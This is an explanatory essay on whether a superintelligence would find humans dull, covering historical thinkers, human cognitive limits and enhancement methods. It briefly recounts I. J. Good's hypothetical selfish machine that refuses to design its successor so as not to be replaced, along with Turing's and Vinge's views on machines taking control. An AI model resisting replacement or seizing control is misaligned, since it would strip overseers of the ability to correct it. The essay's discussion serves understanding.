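# Would a Superintelligence Find Humans Dull? Human Limits, Post-Human Minds and Humanity's Future

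## What does it mean to ask whether a superintelligence would find people dull?

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain that matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and most writers on the subject now follow him. Nobody has yet shown that they have built one, but novelists, mathematicians and philosophers have argued for more than a century and a half about how such a mind would treat humans. One recurring idea is that it would soon tire of them, as an adult soon tires of a toddler's picture book. To judge whether that is right, and whether it would matter much if it were, we first need to define some terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

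IEEE's *Hyper intelligence* explains that the words "virtually every" in Bostrom's definition separate a superintelligence from a system that beats people at a bounded set of tasks. A chess program that no grandmaster can defeat would not qualify, but a single system that outdid the best mathematicians, diplomats and surgeons at their own work would. The definition covers only performance, so two minds could both meet it and have quite different aims. The word alone is therefore not enough to predict how a superintelligence would behave.

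The wider term "post-human mind" here means any mind, artificial or descended from a human one, whose abilities far exceed what present humans can reach. A woman whose memory and reasoning had grown for centuries through added hardware would have a post-human mind, even though she was born human. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He also questioned what fellow-feeling a mind that grew out of a human one could have, once it had become great enough, with the person it used to be. Human ancestry therefore doesn't guarantee that a post-human mind would be fond of humans.

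Philosophers also distinguish between terminal and instrumental value. Something has terminal value for a mind that wants it for its own sake, as a collector may want an old coin simply to have it. It has instrumental value for a mind that wants it for what it brings, as when a traveller wants the same coin for the bus fare. A superintelligence might want people to exist and do well for their own sake, or it might want them because it needs someone to repair its power supply. It could treat people the same way in both cases for a long time, but its behaviour would differ once the power supply could be repaired without them.

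A thing is "dull" to a mind if it offers that mind nothing it has reason or inclination to keep attending to. The mind need not feel bored. Dullness in this sense is relative to a particular mind, so a thing can be dull to someone and still be important. For example, Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, wrote the pioneering paper on how to program a computer to play chess. Yet when Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked him why he was not more involved with computers, Shannon replied that he found programming "kind of dull". At seventy, he gave his attention to juggling machines and unicycles, gadgets he cheerfully described as totally useless.

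### Interest, regard and fate

People who ask whether a superintelligence would find humans dull usually have more than one question in mind. They may be asking whether it would be interested in people, whether it would give weight to people's interests when deciding what to do (called "regard" from here on), or what would happen to people (their "fate"). The first two are easy to confuse because "interest" can mean either attention to someone or what is good for her, but it is possible to be very interested in a person without giving any weight to what is good for her.

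A biologist can be fascinated by fruit flies and care almost nothing for any single fly. She may watch them court for an hour without looking up, know their nervous system in detail, and dissect several dozen of them in a morning. She values knowledge about flies for its own sake, and the flies only as a means of getting it. Her fascination does lead her to keep flies in bottles with fresh food, but she maintains the stock rather than each fly, under conditions that suit the experiment, and only while she has something left to find out.

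A man might be bored by a neighbour who tells him about the boiler every time they meet. He would cross the road to avoid hearing about it again, but he would also call an ambulance at once if he saw the neighbour fall. His boredom doesn't tempt him to harm the neighbour, because his regard for the neighbour never depended on the conversation.

What happens to people can differ from what a mind's interest in them, or its concern for them, would suggest. A driver who is fond of hedgehogs may run one over in the dark, and a farmer who never thinks about sparrows may feed hundreds of them with the grain he spills. The outcome for the weaker party depends on what else the stronger one is doing, how much it knows about the effects, and whether the two need the same things. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer blunders than a driver at night, but it might also act on a much larger scale.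 An argument from "it would find us dull" to "it would destroy us" or "it would leave us in peace" therefore needs further premises about what the mind wants, whether people help or hinder it in getting that, and whether it gives their interests any weight for their own sake.

### Horses, dogs and ultraintelligent machines

Most of the older writing on the subject relies on comparisons with animals. The comparison goes back at least to *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter of 13 June 1863 to the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a well-known novelist, signed it "Cellarius". He applied the idea of descent to machinery less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had begun with the lever and was now developing far faster than plants or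 animals ever had. He asked what sort of creature would succeed man as master of the earth, and answered that people were building it themselves and would end up being to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to feed and repair them, dispose of their dead and, above all, produce their young. He argued that if every animal in Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and that the machines would be as badly off, or worse, if mankind came to an end. This argument gives people only instrumental value, and Butler saw that it would not last. The machines would depend on people to continue their species only until they could reproduce on their own, and he remarked that it was in people's interest to help them do so.

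Butler also imagined machines without jealousy, avarice or ambition, enjoying the contentment "of a spirit that knows no wants". This does not fit very well with his first picture, because a mind that wanted nothing would have no use for a servant and no motive for kindness or cruelty. It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. He included sheep among the animals that people treat kindly on the whole, claimed that meat-eating had added far more to the happiness of the lower animals than it had taken away, and closed by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine.

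Butler observed in the letter that usefulness to man has done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. That complicates the comparison with dogs. People bred dogs over many generations to suit themselves, and the dogs became the junior partner. In Butler's story, people also breed machines to suit themselves, but the machines become the senior partner. There is no precedent for this, even in the history of horses and dogs.

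Nine years later Butler returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, in which one character writes a treatise warning against the machines. The character concedes that man would continue to exist and would probably be better off than before, but calls this future "dishonourable" because humans would rank below the machines. A modern version of this complaint starts from a joke by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. As Meckien (2024) retells it in *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, somebody asked Minsky about humanity's future relationship with computers and he replied, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that even this outcome would be a disaster. He draws on the political philosophy of Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree whenever others have the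 power to interfere with her at will, however gently they behave. On this view, a superintelligence could have plenty of regard for people and still leave them with a bad fate, because everything they had would depend on its goodwill. This argument will not move a reader who cares only about comfort, because the disagreement is about what counts as faring well.

By the middle of the twentieth century, the machines were computers, and the people writing about them built or programmed them. A timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a 1951 talk by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing thought that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should therefore expect them to take control at some stage. In the quoted lines, he bases this prediction on the machines' ability and doesn't mention a motive.

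The statistician Irving John Good, Turing's wartime colleague, explained in more detail how machines could surpass people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

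Good's sentence about the last invention ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". New Statesman (2023) printed the passage without this clause, the only part about what the machine would want. Good (1962) had already discussed machine motives in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that machines would offer useful political advice if "properly 'motivated'". To the objection that a thing without pleasure or pain cannot have motives, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had them, and that machines might be able to feel pleasure and pain after all. He even considered a selfish machine that refused to design its successor because it did not want to be replaced, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. Today that proposal reads more like a description of the danger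 than a solution to it. Throughout, Good assumed that motives are part of the design and that the builders can correct them.

Good later lost his confidence, though for a different reason. In a 1998 autobiographical fragment quoted by New Statesman, he wrote of himself in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would prevent them from stopping the machines, so the fault in this version lies with the builders' motives.

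Vinge admired Good's account of the runaway but thought he had stopped short of its worst consequences. Such a machine, he wrote, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. In his view, physical extinction was one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening, and he invited readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. People pamper some animals, eat others, experiment on others and destroy the homes of many more without noticing. The gap in intelligence between a person and a pig is much the same as between a person and a dog, but the pig fares worse because people want something different from it. So even if a superintelligence stood as far above people as people stand above animals, we could not tell from that alone which animal's treatment to expect. Vinge also saw a reason for hope that these comparisons leave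 out, which is that a creature designed from scratch might be far more benign than one that inherited its temper from "fang and talon".

The most famous comparison comes from Shannon, though most people know it in a form he may never have used. In the popular version, he looks forward to a time when people will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and adds that he is rooting for the machines. In the interview as Liversidge reprinted it, these remarks come from two separate answers. Shannon said he was rooting for machines when Liversidge asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him. Later, when Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, Shannon said that he could, very easily, that he saw no limit to what machines could do, and that he could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". The interview first appeared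 in a slightly different form in the magazine *Omni* in August 1987, so an editor there may have joined the two remarks.

In context, Shannon's first remark is about progress in machinery and his second is about friendship between unequal parties. Run together, they sound like a man cheering on his own side's defeat. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents the line as a warning in its headline, but finds companionship and mutual love in it in the article. Shannon offered no theory of what the robots would want. He told Liversidge that he did not know whether machines would replace people, and Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on a visit to him in 1989, reports that he doubted they "would take over". If his comparison assumes anything about the robots' motives, it is that they would enjoy our company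 roughly as we enjoy a dog's, which does not depend on the dog being clever.

The dispute now centres on whether a superintelligence would find people interesting. One claim is that it would, and that it would keep them for that reason. The entrepreneur Elon Musk has voiced this hope for his own company's AI. The other claim is that it would find people dull and therefore ignore them. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* quotes another remark of Musk's that describes this dullness as "like talking to a tree".

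## How limited is human thinking?

Compared with the machines people have built, a human brain works slowly and holds little in mind at once. In the best-known estimate of its speed, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the California Institute of Technology biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to single out one possibility from about a thousand. Throughput is the rate at which a person makes such selections, counting only the differences that matter to the task.

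### Ten bits a second

An advanced typist copying an English manuscript manages 120 words a minute, which is two words or about ten characters a second. A keyboard has some thirty keys for letters and punctuation, so one might credit her with five bits per character, because 2⁵ is 32. That is far too much, since English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit once we allow for this. The sum is therefore:

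2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that they rely on the predictability of the text and that the correction is fair.

Slow fingers don't explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. The American record holder Tommy Cherry memorised a cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, while his hands had little to do. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds works out at about 18 bits a second, and the record for memorising binary digits over five minutes works out at about 5.

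The senses take in far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the six million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. They round this to a billion, divide it by the roughly ten bits a second that people act on, and conclude that the senses gather about a hundred million bits for each one that guides behaviour. Nobody has a good explanation for a ratio of that size.

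The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough estimate. Zheng and Meister ran no new experiments, as Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* explains, and the results they gathered range from about 5 to 50 bits a second. Reading is put at 28 to 45, listening to English at 13, and speech in a survey of 17 languages at 39. The rate depends heavily on the unit measured. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. At the low end, people pointing with an ordinary mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

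Other critics object that the estimate leaves out unconscious processing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times in 2024 that including the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

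Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that bodily posture carries about 465 bits of information a second. It bases this on 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. This repeats the mistake about the keyboard by treating each position as independent of the others. A knee that was straight a tenth of a second ago is probably still straight, and we can infer a good deal about a walker's right leg from her left. The true figure must be lower, though it could easily exceed ten bits a second.

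*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) partly reconciles the two sides by separating a choice from its execution. A skilled cuber decides a few times a second which face to turn. Her practised hands, her spinal cord and the cube's mechanism carry out the turn, and only the decisions count towards the ten bits. Jiang leaves open whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs internally, since all existing measurements depend on a body performing a fixed task. Zheng and Meister regard that stream as an illusion. They argue that because a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, she feels as though she could do them all at once.

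Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how good the thinking is. A chess player who has 32 legal moves and thinks for five minutes produces at most five bits, or a sixtieth of a bit a second, and may still find a move that nobody else would have found. *Information Theory and Cognition* recalls that Shannon disliked the loose use of his theory in other fields. The theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, whereas a thinker usually cares about a particular one. The estimate does bear on how much one person can learn. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than four gigabytes.

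### What fits in mind at once

Working memory holds the few things people can keep in mind while they think about them. The psychologist George Miller made its limits famous in 1956 with an article on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two", which drew on two kinds of experiment. In one, listeners heard single tones and had to identify each one from a known set. They began to make mistakes once the set had more than about six tones. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* puts the average capacity across many such studies at around 2.5 bits, or between five and six categories. In the other, people heard a list of digits or words and repeated it in order, and they usually managed about seven items.

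Miller noticed that the limit on lists applies to "chunks", or familiar units, however much each one contains. A man who had taught himself to rename groups of binary digits could repeat about forty digits in a row. In 2001 another psychologist, Nelson Cowan, argued that seven is too high, because people silently rehearse a list and group its items as they go. He collected experiments that make both difficult. In some, participants repeated an irrelevant word while a list was presented, or heard a list that stopped without warning. In others, they saw coloured squares for a fraction of a second and then had to say whether one had changed. They did well with three or four squares and worse with more, and Cowan put the limit at about four chunks.

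Experts can pack a lot into one chunk. A chess master, for example, sees a castled king and its pawns as a single unit. The limit on working memory matters most when the material is new, because someone weighing six unfamiliar quantities that all depend on one another has no familiar patterns for grouping them.

People also think about one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one, although a player who could consider them all at once would have a huge advantage. They suggest that this habit may go back to the earliest nervous systems, which steered one body along one path towards food.

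### Neurons and electronics

An average neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires only a few times a second, while the transistors in an ordinary processor can switch billions of times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second and the slowest at about one. Signals in computers travel at around 10⁸ metres a second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020). A signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain along the fastest fibres, but would cross the same distance in a computer in 1.5 nanoseconds.

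A million-fold difference in signal speed would not necessarily make a machine think a million times faster. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, all able to work at once, and computers use most of their power to move data. Nervous systems also perform better than their slow parts might suggest. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, describe how components that trade speed against accuracy can together control movement remarkably fast.

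A bigger brain would help less than it seems, because signals would have further to travel, and faster fibres have to be thicker, so they take up the extra room. Jiang notes that brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals while the main brain rhythms hardly change, perhaps because a small number of thick, fast fibres make up for the distance. A computer can fill a building, but a baby's head must fit through its mother's pelvis. Biologists disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply does more to limit growth before birth.

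The brain uses about 20 watts, a fifth of what the resting body needs. That comes to some 400 kilocalories a day, which our ancestors had to get by hunting or gathering. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that about 3 of those watts go to computing and communication, and that the same work physically requires at least 2.37 watts. If that were right, the brain would be 79 per cent efficient at this work, and evolution could hardly have made it more so.

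By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 2.37 watts could power at most about 8 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. *Artificial Stupidity* cites a much lower upper limit from Bostrom of about 10¹⁷ operations a second for the whole brain. If each operation erases one bit, the minimum power falls to 0.3 milliwatts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.37 watts. The claim that the brain is almost perfectly efficient therefore depends on a very generous estimate of how much it computes. Today's chips are far less efficient than brains by either estimate, but their owners can buy more electricity.

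### Near the minimum?

Bostrom writes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*).

One can reconstruct an argument for this from three premises: founding a technological civilisation takes some minimum of intelligence, natural selection raised our ancestors' intelligence in small steps, and a species that passes the minimum builds its civilisation much faster than its brain evolves. So the members of a young civilisation will be only just clever enough to have founded it. Similarly, a girl who grows a few centimetres a year and opens the larder on the first day she can reach the latch will be only just tall enough to open it.

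The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which fits the archaeological record only loosely. Skeletons much like ours date back about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Peoples in the Near East, China and the Americas then took it up independently within several thousand years of one another, long after their ancestors had separated. It would be a strange coincidence if each had gained the last bit of intelligence it needed at nearly the same time. The warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age explains the timing better, perhaps together with denser populations and more inherited knowledge.

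So people were probably clever enough long before they began, and their intelligence had some time to rise past the minimum. But 300,000 years is only about a tenth of the two to three million years our ancestors' brains took to triple in size, so "fairly near the minimum" still seems a reasonable guess.

Evidence that something other than toolmaking drove the growth of human intelligence would further weaken the argument. If people grew clever mainly by outwitting rivals or impressing mates, they could have become more intelligent than farming and metalwork require before anyone tried either. Finding an animal with mental abilities close to ours that lacked some other requirement for technology would also count against the argument. A dolphin as clever as a person, for example, would still have no hands and no way to light a fire. The last requirement to be met might then have been physical,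 and the first species to meet it could already have had more intelligence than it needed.

None of this shows that people are far from the maximum, since a species can be close to both limits if there is little room between them. Other evidence suggests there is more room. People differ greatly in ability even though they have heads of similar size and eat similar amounts, so a typical brain does not seem to be as capable as its materials allow. Nerve speed, pelvis width and food supply also constrain only animals. The ceiling for biological brains may be quite low, but that would tell us little about the ceiling for machines.

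### Writing, institutions and computers

These are the limits of a single brain, and people rarely rely on one brain alone. Writing reduces how much they have to hold in mind. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but many can do it on paper, where they need to attend to only a couple of digits at a time. Writing also lets people use what others worked out centuries earlier. A person tends to think about one thing at a time, but institutions allow a thousand researchers to pursue a thousand questions at once. Computers remove the brain's limits on speed and accuracy for any task that somebody can turn into a procedure. Comparing a superintelligence with an unaided person would therefore understate what humanity can do.

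What these aids leave in place is the narrow passage into and out of each head. *Leverage Laws* (2026) works this out for people who use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The time that an exchange takes is:

(bits the person sends ÷ her rate of expression) + (bits she receives ÷ her rate of intake)

Suppose she types 1,000 bits of instructions at 10 bits a second and gets back a report of 20,000 words, or about 100,000 bits. The typing takes less than two minutes. Reading the report at 28 bits a second, the lower of Zheng and Meister's reading rates, takes about an hour. The formula does not include the agent's speed, so a faster agent would not shorten either part. She could ask for a summary, but then she would have to trust the agent's judgement about what to leave out. This calculation leaves open whether drugs, genes or implants could raise her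 typing and reading rates.

Institutions are also limited by how much their members can tell each other. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950, so large organisations pass summaries up a hierarchy, and the director of a big laboratory doesn't know most of what her staff know. Related facts can go unconnected for years because different people know them. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described what fish oil does to the blood, while another described problems with similar features of the blood in Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Hardly anyone had read both, and nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help such patients. Libraries, colleagues and computers help people think, which raises the standard a superintelligence has to beat. But a superintelligence could use them too, and it would still have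 the advantage of being able to read both sets of papers at once.

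## Can human minds be made substantially better?

Most methods of improving the human mind have either small proven effects or large unproven ones. Cognitive enhancement is the use of drugs, genetic selection, devices or other means to improve human mental abilities, and researchers usually measure it in IQ points. Psychologists set the IQ scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15, so about two in three people score between 85 and 115. The scale ranks people against other people, so it cannot measure how far a superintelligence would stand above them.

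### School and stimulants

Schooling has the best evidence behind it. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison of graduates with early leavers would exaggerate what school does. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates covering 615,812 people, all from studies with some way round this problem. They found gains of 1 to 5 points for each extra year, depending on the method:

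- Studies that adjusted for an earlier test score gave 1.2 points.
- Studies of laws that made some children stay on at school gave 2.1 points. Norway, for example, added two compulsory years in the 1960s, district by district, and later tests of military conscripts showed a gain of 3.7 points a year.
- Studies that used the date-of-birth cutoff for starting school gave 5.2 points.

The highest figure is the least useful for estimating a lasting gain, because the children in those studies were about ten, many of their tests covered school subjects, and nobody had followed them into adulthood. The people affected by changes in the law were 48 on average when they took the test, so 2 points per extra year of school is a more reasonable guess. Four extra years would then add 8 points if the gains accumulate, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous test of whether they do. They also could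 not tell whether school had raised general ability or only narrower skills.

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Better nutrition and less exposure to lead may have contributed. The rise may now be ending, and neither improvement would do much for a child who is already well fed and not exposed to lead.

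Stimulant drugs do less for healthy people than their reputation suggests. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved it by 0.21, and d-amphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ test, 0.21 standard deviations would be about three points, and the benefit would wear off with the dose.

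*Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* covers 48 studies and 1,409 people, and concludes that the effects of amphetamine and methylphenidate are "probably modest overall". The largest benefit was to memory after a delay, but there were signs that journals had published positive results and left out negative ones. The drugs may also increase energy and motivation more than ability. That could help a student finish an essay, but it wouldn't help her understand an argument that was previously beyond her.

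### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs, and the parents or doctors choose which embryo to implant. Companies now offer to rank the embryos by polygenic score, which adds up thousands of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with a trait in large samples of people.

We can work out the expected gain in a few steps. Let r be the correlation between the score and IQ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means perfect prediction. Across the whole population, the IQs that the score predicts have a standard deviation of 15 × r. Embryos from one couple vary less, because only about half the variance in the score lies within families. Halving the variance divides the standard deviation by √2. Finally, the best of ten random draws from a bell curve stands on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So:

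gain = 1.54 × 15 × r ÷ √2

If r is 0.3, the gain is about 4.9 IQ points over a randomly chosen embryo from the same couple. The gain grows slowly with the number of embryos. With the same score, the best of five would gain 3.7 points and the best of a hundred 8.0. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports that many couples get only two or three viable embryos from a cycle. The gain would then be 1.8 points with two embryos or 2.7 with three.

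The formula assumes that every embryo could become a healthy baby, that the scores follow a bell curve and that the parents are no more genetically similar than strangers. It also assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, which is often untrue. For example, a variant may be more common among families who also send their children to better schools. It will then correlate with high test scores even if it has no effect on the brain. But it won't help predict which of two brothers is more intelligent, because they share their ancestry and usually their school. Companies that sell embryo ranking therefore need to test their scores on siblings, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains.

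Published estimates differ mainly in the value of r. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) notes that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, and that the choice would need a far more accurate predictor than anyone had. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated that the scores then available would add about 2.5 points on average, with wide uncertainty for any one child. They also found that in large real families, the child with the top score for height usually wasn't the tallest. Later, The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimated that selecting among ten embryos with polygenic scores could add at most about 6 points.

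The screening companies claim larger gains. Fechtel's *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) reports that Herasight, which entered the market in 2025, has advertised up to 9 points. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics announced 14 in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14 points is the expected difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who don't screen can expect an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the gain from screening is about half that, or 7 points.

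| Estimate | Gain from the best of ten | r needed in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 11.5 points | 0.70 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | about 3 points | 0.18 |
| The Infinitesimal, upper bound | about 6 points | 0.37 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | about 7 points | 0.44 |

Nucleus's arithmetic is consistent, since the company claims that its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings, and the square root of 0.19 is 0.44. The 19 per cent is open to doubt because of how Nucleus calculated it. The company tested the score on a reasoning test from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, then adjusted the result upwards because the test measures ability imprecisely. This is legitimate in principle, but the result then depends on an estimate of how imprecise the test is. For comparison, the academic score in *Charting the cognitive development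 of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* had a correlation of 0.35 with general ability at age 25, without any adjustment for the weaker prediction within families.

A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already advised clinics not to use polygenic screening for now. Even if the companies are right, a typical customer would gain roughly what two to four more years of school might give.

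### Going beyond what the parents carry

Shulman and Bostrom saw much more potential in repeating the selection. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and start again. Each round might take six months instead of a human generation. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* suggests that the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, and identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main obstacle. Researchers also derive the scores used to choose embryos from people alive today, so the scores may be wrong for combinations of genes that no living person has.

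Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, but each variant has only a small effect on intelligence. *Embryo editing* cites a 2015 study in which the strongest association with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) was worth just under half an IQ point. A gain of 15 points would need about 31 edits of that size, and most variants have smaller effects. Statistical associations also tend to identify a stretch of DNA rather than the exact change responsible, so some of the edits would do nothing. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, but no published human trial contradicts him.

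### Implants and emulation

A brain-computer interface records brain activity, and a program turns it into text, speech or cursor movements. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported on a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Electrodes in her brain let a computer produce 62 words a minute as she tried to speak, with about one word in four wrong when using a large vocabulary. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reached 97.5 per cent accuracy at about 32 words a minute with a man who had the same disease.

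Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. The method that gave ten bits a second for a fast typist puts 62 words a minute at about five, before errors are subtracted. Cursor control has come closer to normal. In 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported that its first participant had reached 8 bits a second, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse.

These devices restore a lost ability, which matters a great deal to people who can't speak or move, but none has let its user communicate faster than a healthy person. Bostrom doubts that implants will produce a superintelligence, and *SRG 4* summarises his reasons: surgery is risky, our eyes and fingers already work well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. The blindfolded cubers were hardly faster than the typists, which supports the last reason. An implant that improved memory might avoid this objection.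 In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in a few epilepsy patients, using patterns recorded when the same patients had remembered correctly. The patients' short-term recall improved by about a third. But many such patients have poor memories to begin with, so the stimulation may have repaired a deficit rather than improved on healthy memory.

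Whole-brain emulation would simulate a brain on a computer. Researchers would have to scan the brain in enough detail to trace its wiring, then work out how each connection behaves. They have traced the wiring of small animals' brains. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons would respond when the fly tasted sugar.

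A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what neurons do. Biologists have had the wiring of a tiny worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but still cannot fully reproduce its behaviour on a computer. Even a successful emulation of a human brain would at first be no cleverer than the person it copied. However, it would not depend on a skull or food, and its owners could add hardware to it.

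### Why didn't evolution do it already?

In "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009), Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed a test for any enhancement: its proponents should be able to explain why, if the change is so good, we did not evolve that way. They compare the human body to a complicated machine that works well and that we only partly understand. They describe three kinds of explanation that can pass the test.

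Circumstances may have changed since the human brain evolved. A brain that used more energy was a serious disadvantage to a hunter in a lean winter, but it matters little to someone who lives near a supermarket. A baby whose head is too big for the birth canal can now be delivered by caesarean section.

We may also want traits that natural selection did not favour. Selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and a talent for proving theorems may not have done so. A change that makes someone a better mathematician but a less eager parent could be an enhancement by her standards, even though selection would remove it.

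Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the change. It works by small steps, each of which has to produce an organism that can survive, and no series of such steps leads from a neuron to a transistor. It is also slow to remove slightly harmful mutations, and everyone carries many of them. An embryo edited to remove them might do better than any natural one.

Stimulants do badly on this test. The body already makes the chemicals whose action these drugs increase, and it could easily have evolved to make more, so the present level is probably a compromise between alertness and something else, such as sleep or flexibility. The small effects in the trials are consistent with this. Genetic selection does better, though the test gives a reason to check whether variants that raise cognitive scores also lower fertility or health. Implants and emulation pass easily because evolution could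 not have built them, but passing removes only one reason for doubt, and they may still not work.

### A generation against a product cycle

A child from an embryo chosen this month will be born in the summer of 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. AI develops much faster. In 2019, text from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 often became incoherent within a page. In July 2025, when a child born in 2019 was about six, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

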